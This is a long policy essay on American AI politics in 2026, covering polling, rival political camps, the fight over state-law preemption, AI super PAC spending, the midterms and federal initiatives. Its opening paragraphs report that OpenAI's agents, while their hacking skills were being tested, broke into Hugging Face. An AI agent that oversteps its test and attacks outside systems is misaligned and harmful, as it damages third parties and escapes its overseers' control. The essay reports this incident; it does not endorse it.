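Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, would change the mood in Washington. Something close to such a demonstration happened in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report.

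The break-in was sudden, unusual and harmful, so it fits the definition of a focusing event. But like the Three Mile Island accident, it did little visible damage, and most people had no connection with the company. No pollster seems to have published results for the same AI question from just before and just after the break-in, so only rough comparisons are possible.

| Measure | Before the break-in | After |
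|---|---|---|
| Named technology as the most important problem (Gallup, adults) | 1% in April, under 0.5% in May and June | 1% in September |
| AI is good for society | 37% of registered voters (Fox, November 2025) | 42% of adults (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026) |
| Oppose a local data centre | About 70% of people (Gallup, May) | 65% of adults (August survey), 76% of voters (November exit poll) |

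The Fox figure comes from Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, and Gallup's figure on data centres comes from Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). None of the three comparisons shows a clear turn against AI. AI appears slightly more popular in the table after it attacked a company, but this is more likely because the questions and the people answering them differed.

Only the Gallup series repeats the same question to the same kind of sample. A rise to even 5% would have stood out in a survey of more than a thousand people, and none had occurred by September. The break-in therefore did not make AI a leading national problem in the public's mind. It could still have deepened the worries of people who already ranked AI fifth or tenth, but Gallup's question would not detect that.

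A survey already under way when news breaks can provide better evidence, because researchers can compare people interviewed before and after. Gallup's July survey, which ran from the 1st to the 19th, was in progress when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But it ended the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and fewer than six people named technology, too few for a comparison.

In October, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, as one would expect if people remembered the break-in. It was the most common fear on the list, and majorities in every party and age group shared it. But the question had not been asked before, so nobody can say whether the figure had risen. Even a clear rise between June and October could have had other causes. By then, technology leaders had warned about AI and called for a slowdown, Trump had met several of them at the White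 House, and candidates had spent months attacking data centres.

Concern about AI was also growing before the break-in. In Fox's December 2025 survey, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. If that trend continued, the figure would reach about 66% or 67% by December 2026. The poll has a margin of error of three points, so only a figure in the seventies could reasonably be attributed to the events of 2026, and even then the break-in would be only one possible cause.

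## Which political camps disagree over AI, and could they combine?

Most American voters want safeguards on AI but disagree about who should provide them, which gives organised groups plenty of room to influence Congress. The six most active camps so far are loose groupings, and some people belong to two of them. Three broadly want AI built faster and three want it restrained, but camps that agree about speed often disagree about money or the power of the states.

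### Three camps that want faster development

Technology investors make the most direct case for speed. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Harm from delay is harder to see than harm from a new product, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if AI had found a drug two years earlier. Andreessen's argument, like I. J. Good's in 1965, depends on people staying in control of what they build.

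Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the main funders of Leading the Future, a campaign network that wants light regulation under one national set of rules. Zac Moffatt, one of its leaders, said in September 2026 that the country had "an enormous opportunity to continue leading the world in AI", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

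The camp's best practical argument is about the cost of following different rules in every state. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that small businesses suffer most from inconsistent rules. Some online safety laws, for instance, make companies check users' ages but restrict the personal information they would need to do it.

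The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster use of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on his assumption that state laws slow the use of AI.

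Security hawks want the United States to have better AI than China. The clearest statement of their view came in 2024, when the US-China commissioners, who came from both parties, proposed an AGI programme. A government could accept their argument without being sure that AGI is close. If there is a modest chance that the first country to build AGI gains a lasting military advantage, discovering this too late could be far worse than spending too much.

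Hawks disagree with many investors over chip sales to China. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later released records showing that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of the chips had shipped by then.

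Free-market critics welcome privately funded AI development and distrust both subsidies and regulation. The Cato Institute opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national ban on data centres, but thinks towns should be free to reject them. It objects to state laws on how companies develop AI models, because a law passed in Colorado or California could become "de facto federal regulation". The camp's best argument against a national AGI project is that officials spend other people's money and have little reason to stop a failing project. The disappointing record of federal energy research gives that argument some support.

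### Three camps that want restraint

Populist and religious conservatives fear that AI will take away people's work and dignity. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the National Conservatism Conference in 2025 that the AI revolution was working against ordinary working people. That year two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter. They welcomed AI that would help cure diseases, but warned against building machines that were smarter than people and that nobody could control. This camp's central argument is that work, family and faith give people a worth that no government payment could replace, so a country could become worse even if AI made it richer.

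Progressives and unions worry more about who gains from AI. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said after the midterms that the new House majority must make it "a top priority" to protect Americans from "AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). He was calling AI a top priority in order to restrain it. This camp's best argument is that the owners of AI companies will keep most of the profits, while workers lose bargaining power and neighbours of data centres pay higher electricity bills. In October, House progressives also introduced a resolution against any bailout if the AI boom collapses (HR NEWS, 2026). Unions have mixed interests because building data centres creates work for electricians and construction workers.

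Safety advocates think developers do not understand their most capable systems well enough to release them, or perhaps even build them, without outside checks. State legislators Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California wrote some of the first American laws on the subject. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First, a campaign network that wants companies to be more open about risks and governments to monitor them.

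The strongest reason supporters of AI legislation give is that a company that slows down alone will lose customers to rivals that do not. But they disagree about how far to go. Public First would let development continue under stricter rules, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international halt.

### Party labels are a poor guide

Leading the Future has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) contrasts two advertisements whose slogans have nothing to do with AI. An online one from the Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while the other called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom the network also backed, a "MAGA warrior".

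Public First is organised the same way, and the two networks took unexpected sides in one Florida district. Leading the Future's Democratic arm helped the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in his primary, while Public First's Republican arm spent nearly $857,000 to help his eventual Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won in November.

Republican divisions over AI are especially clear in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In February 2026 the Trump White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Opposing the White House on AI did not stop him from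 winning, though the result does not show that voters chose him because of AI.

In Congress, two Democrats and a Republican will lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen House members. It aims to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

### The AI companies disagree too

In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems were beginning to help improve their successors across the industry, and proposed three steps:

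1. Outside evaluators should work inside AI companies.
2. The companies should coordinate the pace of development.
3. Countries should cooperate on it as well.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

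Zuckerberg's reply matters because a company can let in evaluators on its own, but coordinating the pace of development works only if nearly every leading developer joins. American competition law could also be an obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

The companies' leaders do not always act in line with what they say about AI policy. Altman endorsed a slower pace, but Brockman and his wife had already given $25 million to a network that opposes most state AI rules. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department each sued over Colorado's AI law. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court ruled on either suit.

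Anthropic supports the other side. It has given $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, on the condition that none of the money goes towards influencing elections. Critics can reasonably point to commercial motives on both sides. Safety rules cost less, relative to revenue, for a large company that already has a safety team, while light rules suit investors with stakes in many new companies. These motives don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they make it harder for either to claim that it speaks for the public.

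### Where the camps agree

The table summarises the usual position of each camp. The entries are judgements, and every camp has members who would object to theirs.

| Camp | Build faster? | Spend public money on it? | Override state AI laws? | Require safety rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology investors | Yes | Some | Yes | Light national ones |
| Security hawks | Yes | Yes | Split | Yes, on security and exports |
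| Free-market critics | Yes, with private money | No | Partly | Very few |
| Populist and religious conservatives | No | No | No | Yes |
| Progressives and unions | No | Not for private companies | No | Yes |
| Safety advocates | No | On safety research | Only if federal law is strong | Yes |
| **Is there a majority of camps?** | No, three against three | No | No | Yes, four of six |
| **Is there a majority of voters?** | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

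The entry for voters on speed reflects several polls. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32% wanted them to continue.

Counting the camps can't predict a vote, because they differ greatly in size, but it does suggest that bargaining would be hardest over public spending. Only the hawks clearly want to spend a lot of public money on building AI, and that spending separates a national programme from a policy of leaving companies alone.

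Supporters of safety rules also agree less than they seem to. Hawks mainly want to stop China from stealing AI models, while conservatives want to protect children, unions want to protect jobs and safety advocates want to prevent disasters. A bill that required companies to report serious incidents and guard their models against theft could satisfy parts of all four camps. Adding a ban on using AI to replace workers would please many unions but lose the support of most hawks.

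Camps can also trade concessions. Investors might accept safety audits in return for Congress overriding state laws, and some safety advocates might accept the loss of state laws if the federal rules were strict enough. Members of Congress tried such a trade in 2026.

### The fight over state laws

States have written most American AI law because Congress has passed no general AI law. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies responded by asking for preemption, a national law that overrides state laws.

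The first big attempt failed in 2025. Supporters added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. Fewer senators opposed preemption in principle than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Even so, hardly any senator was willing to defend the moratorium in a recorded vote.

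Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill. Trump then turned to executive action against state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would already conflict with federal rules. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

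The attempted trade began in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of leading AI developers twice a year but frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Soon afterwards, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, including Fiefia, who later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

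Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, an amount only the largest projects reach. It would stop states from placing new obligations on those developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, apply their general laws to AI and regulate the businesses that use it.

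After the Democrats won the House, Trahan began rewriting that part of the bill. On 19 November she published an outline under which the federal law would be a floor. Fiefia's bill in Utah, for example, would have given developers 15 days to report a safety incident. Suppose that Utah passed it, another state allowed 60 days and Congress chose 30. If the federal law replaced all state rules, every developer would have 30 days. If it were a floor, Utah could keep its 15-day limit, but the federal limit would replace the other state's 60-day one.

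A federal floor gives the companies much less of what they want, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's law. It could also cause arguments about which law is stricter. If one state required a yearly audit and another required a public safety plan but no audit, a court would have to decide whether either law protects people more than the federal rule does.

According to Politico reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her new version would also make companies disclose when they use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. The election therefore improved the bill's chances in the House but may have driven away its Republican author.

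On 22 November the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to handle national and international risks and leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia favours a similar split. Some cases would be hard to assign to either level of government, since a chatbot that harms a child in Utah may use a model that a Californian company sells everywhere.

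### What the campaign groups spent

The two campaign networks work mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Both networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to reward allies and punish critics in both parties.

Journalists have published very different totals for election spending by AI groups in 2026. CNBC based its count, relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. Bloomberg used the figure Public First gave for its own network. Molly White, a writer who runs the Citation Needed project, has counted Leading the Future's network separately.

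| Whose count | Leading the Future | Public First and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC, federal candidates, to 20 October | About $34 million | About $39 million |
| Citation Needed, independent spending | $37.3 million | Not in this count |
| Bloomberg, after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |

Transfers between committees explain some of the confusion. By 14 October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees and none directly to advertisements about candidates, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Adding the transfers to the advertisements they paid for counts the same money twice. Some spending also falls outside federal races, such as the more than $2 million the network spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. CNBC's figures, the best for comparing the two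 sides in races for Congress, suggest that both spent similar amounts.

The networks also announced far more money than they had received. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing with the FEC shows $50.3 million received by the end of that year. In a complaint filed in May, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, accused two of the network's committees of hiding what they bought by paying through shell companies.

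### The Bores primary

The biggest fight between the networks was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had chosen Alex Bores as its first target because he wrote New York's AI safety law. Its Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which draws on FEC filings. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) counted $21.3 million from both sides, which leaves about $13 million in support of Bores. CNBC and Bloomberg put that figure at about $15 million.

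Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not mean that voters rejected AI regulation. He also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and $10 million from a group backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores said the attacks had helped draw attention to AI. The candidates differed in too many other ways to tell from one primary how many votes the attacks lost or gained him.

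But the victory caused trouble for Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew his second gift, and Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among its donors, said in October that he would not give again. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network had hoped to make legislators afraid of crossing the industry, but many may now be more afraid of receiving its support.

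### What happened in November

By Bloomberg's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, with two races still to be called. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Most of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would probably have won without its help, so its higher win rate may not reflect greater influence. Sledge found that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into closely contested general-election races.

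Leading the Future did badly in riskier races. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans the network supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost. But Republicans lost almost everywhere in the same elections, so these defeats are weak evidence about AI.

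The winning candidates Public First supported included Wiener; Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law; and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Several other Republicans it supported lost. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that opposes candidates the AI industry favours, spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a sitting California Democrat. He lost to a candidate the group had supported.

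Candidates do not always side with their funders either. McAdams was one of the largest beneficiaries of Leading the Future, but after winning he called for "federal guardrails" on AI. Donalds took the network's money in Florida and then supported state regulations that its funders opposed. Campaign groups may get more from access to lawmakers than from changing who wins, especially if they only want to stop a bill.

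The results also weakened the "beat China" argument, which had united investors and hawks. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". If Republican candidates come to agree with her, the two camps will need to give voters another reason to support an AI programme.

### Could Congress pass a national AGI project?

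Suppose a bill in Congress would spend $100 billion a year on a national AGI project and stop states from regulating AI development. Hawks would like the spending, and investors would like the limit on states, though some would worry about competing with the government. Free-market critics would also support the limit on states but oppose the spending. Conservatives, progressives and safety advocates would each find at least one part unacceptable, so the bill would start with the support of two of the six camps.

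Democrats will have 260 of the 435 House seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. Republicans will have at least 173. The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favourites in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, so the final count will probably be 260 to 175. The Senate count will be 56 to 44.

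A bill needs 218 votes in the House if everyone votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority block a vote. We assume that Trump supports the bill and would sign it.

| | Votes needed | Democrats needed if every Republican votes yes | Democrats needed if one Republican in five votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 218 | 43 of 260 | 78 of 260 |
| Senate | 60 | 16 of 56 | 25 of 56 |

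The last column is more realistic, because Republicans who defend state laws or oppose large subsidies would have a reason to vote no. With that many defections, the bill would need votes from 30% of House Democrats and about 45% of Democratic senators. Democratic leaders would also have to allow a vote. If they refused, 218 House members could force one by signing a petition, but dozens of Democrats would have to publicly defy their leaders.

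Supporters could try to avoid the filibuster with a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Such bills must deal with spending or taxes, so the funding would fit easily but the preemption would not. In 2025 supporters of the moratorium got around this by tying the moratorium to federal broadband money. Even a budget bill would need Democratic votes, and Democrats will control the budget process.

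A different bill would have a better chance if it funded a smaller project, required outside safety tests, protected households from higher electricity costs and kept stronger state laws in force. Hawks, safety advocates and some unions might support it, while most investors and free-market critics would not. If all 56 Democratic senators were in favour, it would need only four Republican votes in the Senate. It could pass the House without Republican votes even if as many as 42 Democrats voted against it.

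Trump would then be the main obstacle. He said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he has since suggested that he might cooperate on health care, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Many Democrats might not, because a project to build AGI would divide progressives and safety advocates even with good safeguards.

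Restrictions on selling chips to China already have support from both parties, and in November the two parties' House leaders, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding them to the year-end defence bill. Hawks want to slow China's military, safety advocates want fewer competitors racing towards AGI, and many progressives want to limit Nvidia's power. These groups can support the same restrictions without agreeing on whether the United States should build AI faster.

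Broader safety rules could attract a similar coalition, but members of Congress disagree about who should write them. In October Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined to rule out a special House committee on AI. By November some Democrats who will chair existing committees were lobbying against it, because it would take work away from theirs.

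## How far has the United States put AI first without agreement?

A bill for a national AGI project would struggle in the new Congress, but a president can sign orders and companies can spend their own money without congressional approval. The Trump administration says that AI comes first. The menu above the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the September renaming order lists nine "Top Priorities", with "Lead the World in AI" first, ahead of the economy and national security. The federal government has put little money or legal force behind that claim. Private companies have spent a great deal on AI, but they also need land, power and permits, which voters in dozens of places tried to withhold in November.

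### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces. He wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

The US-China commissioners wanted the government to build AGI, while the Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up science. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Department of Energy must combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and data in a "closed-loop" platform. In such a loop, an AI system proposes an experiment, a laboratory runs it, and the AI system uses the results to propose the next one. The mission could succeed completely, for instance by finding better battery materials, without bringing AGI any closer.

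The order brought no new money, since only Congress can appropriate it. Eight months later, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). By then more than 15 agencies were taking part, and the Department of Energy had chosen 278 projects. The research ranges from childhood cancer and the electricity grid to parts for nuclear weapons. Kratsios placed the effort in a tradition of "national mobilizations".

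The announcement does not separate new money from the agencies' existing research budgets, or give the number of years the $5 billion covers. Some agencies are contributing data and laboratories as well as grants. Even if the $5 billion were all new and the government spent it in a single year, it would be only about 0.02% of GDP, roughly a twenty-fifth of Apollo's share in its most expensive year. It would be about 0.07% of federal spending, compared with 1% for the Manhattan Project.

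The Genesis Mission is small enough to proceed as long as voters don't object, and most already share aims such as curing cancer. It is therefore weak evidence of whether Americans would accept a programme that raised their taxes or electricity bills.

### A new name and a voluntary accord

In June 2026 Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), in which he attributed America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to Eastern Mirror's *donald trump signs ai order to boost cyber defence*, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of AI models. It tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called parts of it a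 rehash of President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked.

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to cover software that recommends films. It also gives the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a new definition, which Congress would have to pass. Until Congress passes one, federal documents may use "Super Intelligence" for programmes that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

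According to Hindustan Times, the new name was meant to improve AI's reputation. The newspaper cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter safeguards and 73% would oppose a data centre in their community.

On the same day, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies made four promises, which RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes:

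1. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and make sure the models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator will check it too.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

RedState, a conservative opinion site, lists eight signatories, including the heads of Microsoft and Amazon. The official count of six is more reliable, because the White House later named six companies when it met with them. The site's writer, who had worked in regulated industries for 30 years, noticed that the accord sets no standards, so an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules, but those rules may be weak.

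The accord also gives the government no power over what the companies build or how fast, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its job, in Trump's words, is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). The force will consult consumer groups, religious organisations and AI companies, and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

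Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. It also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. Under its reported charter, the Force has 120 days to deliver a report on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It may also consider whether the law should make AI companies tell the government about security breaches. If the 120 days run from 4 October, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

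At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted the charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological dangers, and the control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

The Force's senior membership shows that people near the top of government are paying attention to AI. But according to journalists, its charter provides only for studies and recommendations. Clayton can advise the president but lacks the power General Leslie Groves had to sign contracts and build factories for the Manhattan Project. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, objected that Congress had not authorised the Force. Without that authorisation, another president could abolish it quickly.

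The administration has continued in the same way since the election. On 5 November, two days after the vote, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. The memorandum that created it was dated 13 October, so it was not a response to the result. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate cases about the misuse of AI by foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters. It will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

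On 3 December members of the Super Intelligence Force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make the accord easier to check, since by February anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But these commitments all concern supervision, and nothing the administration has announced since the election would make the companies build faster.

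### Six times Apollo

Private companies have acted on a much larger scale. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, by a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. That was 77% more than in 2025. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the final total will probably be higher. With American GDP at about $30.5 trillion, the early count gives:

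$725 billion ÷ $30,500 billion = 2.4% of GDP

2.4% ÷ 0.4% = 6

The four companies therefore planned to spend about six times as much, relative to the economy, as the government spent on Apollo in its peak year. Some writers compare AI with NASA as a whole instead. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts NASA's peak spending at about 0.8% of GDP, which makes the companies' planned spending three times as large.

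| Spending in one year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, if all $5 billion were new and spent at once | 0.02% |
| Manhattan Project, peak | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak | 0.4% |
| All of NASA, peak | 0.8% |
| Four technology companies, planned for 2026 | 2.4% |
| US defence, 1941 | 5% |
| US defence, 1945 | 37% |

At that rate, the four companies spend the whole $5 billion of the Genesis Mission about every two and a half days.

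The total includes money that isn't spent on AI in the United States. The companies build some of their data centres abroad, Amazon also buys warehouses and delivery vans, and all four run ordinary websites and business software. If 70% of the money stays in the United States and 60% of that is for AI, the remaining $305 billion is 1% of GDP, still two and a half times Apollo's peak. Spending would fall below Apollo's peak share of GDP only if less than about 17% of the total went to AI in the United States.

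Nobody can calculate what share of the spending goes toward AGI, because a company can use the same chips to train a more capable model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. The companies' spending on AGI alone might be more than Apollo's or much less. But the $725 billion leaves out every other company, including OpenAI and xAI.

Apollo's money also went to a single programme. The four companies compete, build similar things and keep their best methods secret, so spending six times Apollo's share of GDP does not produce six times as much progress towards one goal.

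### What would a national project add?

Arden Berg and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out if the government pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of GDP as NASA did at its peak. They assumed the government would spend that share, about $244 billion a year, for three years.

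They estimated the result in four steps:

1. About 80% of the money buys hardware, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. The three years of spending are then worth 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion, or about $780 billion at first-year prices.
2. Each dollar buys 22 billion calculations per second, so the whole sum buys about 1.7 × 10²² per second.
3. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds.
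4. The chips do useful work 40% of the time, but less precise arithmetic doubles their speed, so the total is multiplied by 0.8.

The first method gave about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations, and a second, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gave 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. They thought the country would reach that amount about two years earlier than it otherwise would.

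About half of the gain would come just from pooling chips. Berg and Ho estimated that putting them all under one organisation would make the largest project four or five times bigger, saving about a year even without more money or electricity.

The estimate dates from July 2025, and the companies have since done much of what the public money was supposed to do. An extra $244 billion would add only about a third to what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta plan to spend in 2026. Pooling the companies' chips is now the main thing a government could contribute, but it also needs the most political agreement. Congress or the president would have to persuade or force the four companies to lend their chips to a project that none of them controlled. Force might be unpopular, since even during World War II most Americans disagreed with the government's 1944 seizure of a retail chain.

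A single site for this training run would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it if the government used the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. They also wrote that the government could use the act to requisition power plants, but the act's authority to requisition expired in 1953.

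Berg and Ho say they assumed "ample investment and political support", so their estimate shows what agreement could achieve but not whether agreement is likely. They also warn that some steps take time at any budget, such as the smaller test runs that come before a very large one.

### Forty-odd votes on data centres

Companies have to build data centres in particular towns, even if they raise the money in New York or London. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres, and supporters of restrictions won all but one.

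Sources disagree about how many data center measures were on the ballot. Lundry, who ran a results tracker, counts 47 and says the side favoring restrictions won 46. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that it won 40 of 41. The tracker listed 45 on election night, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

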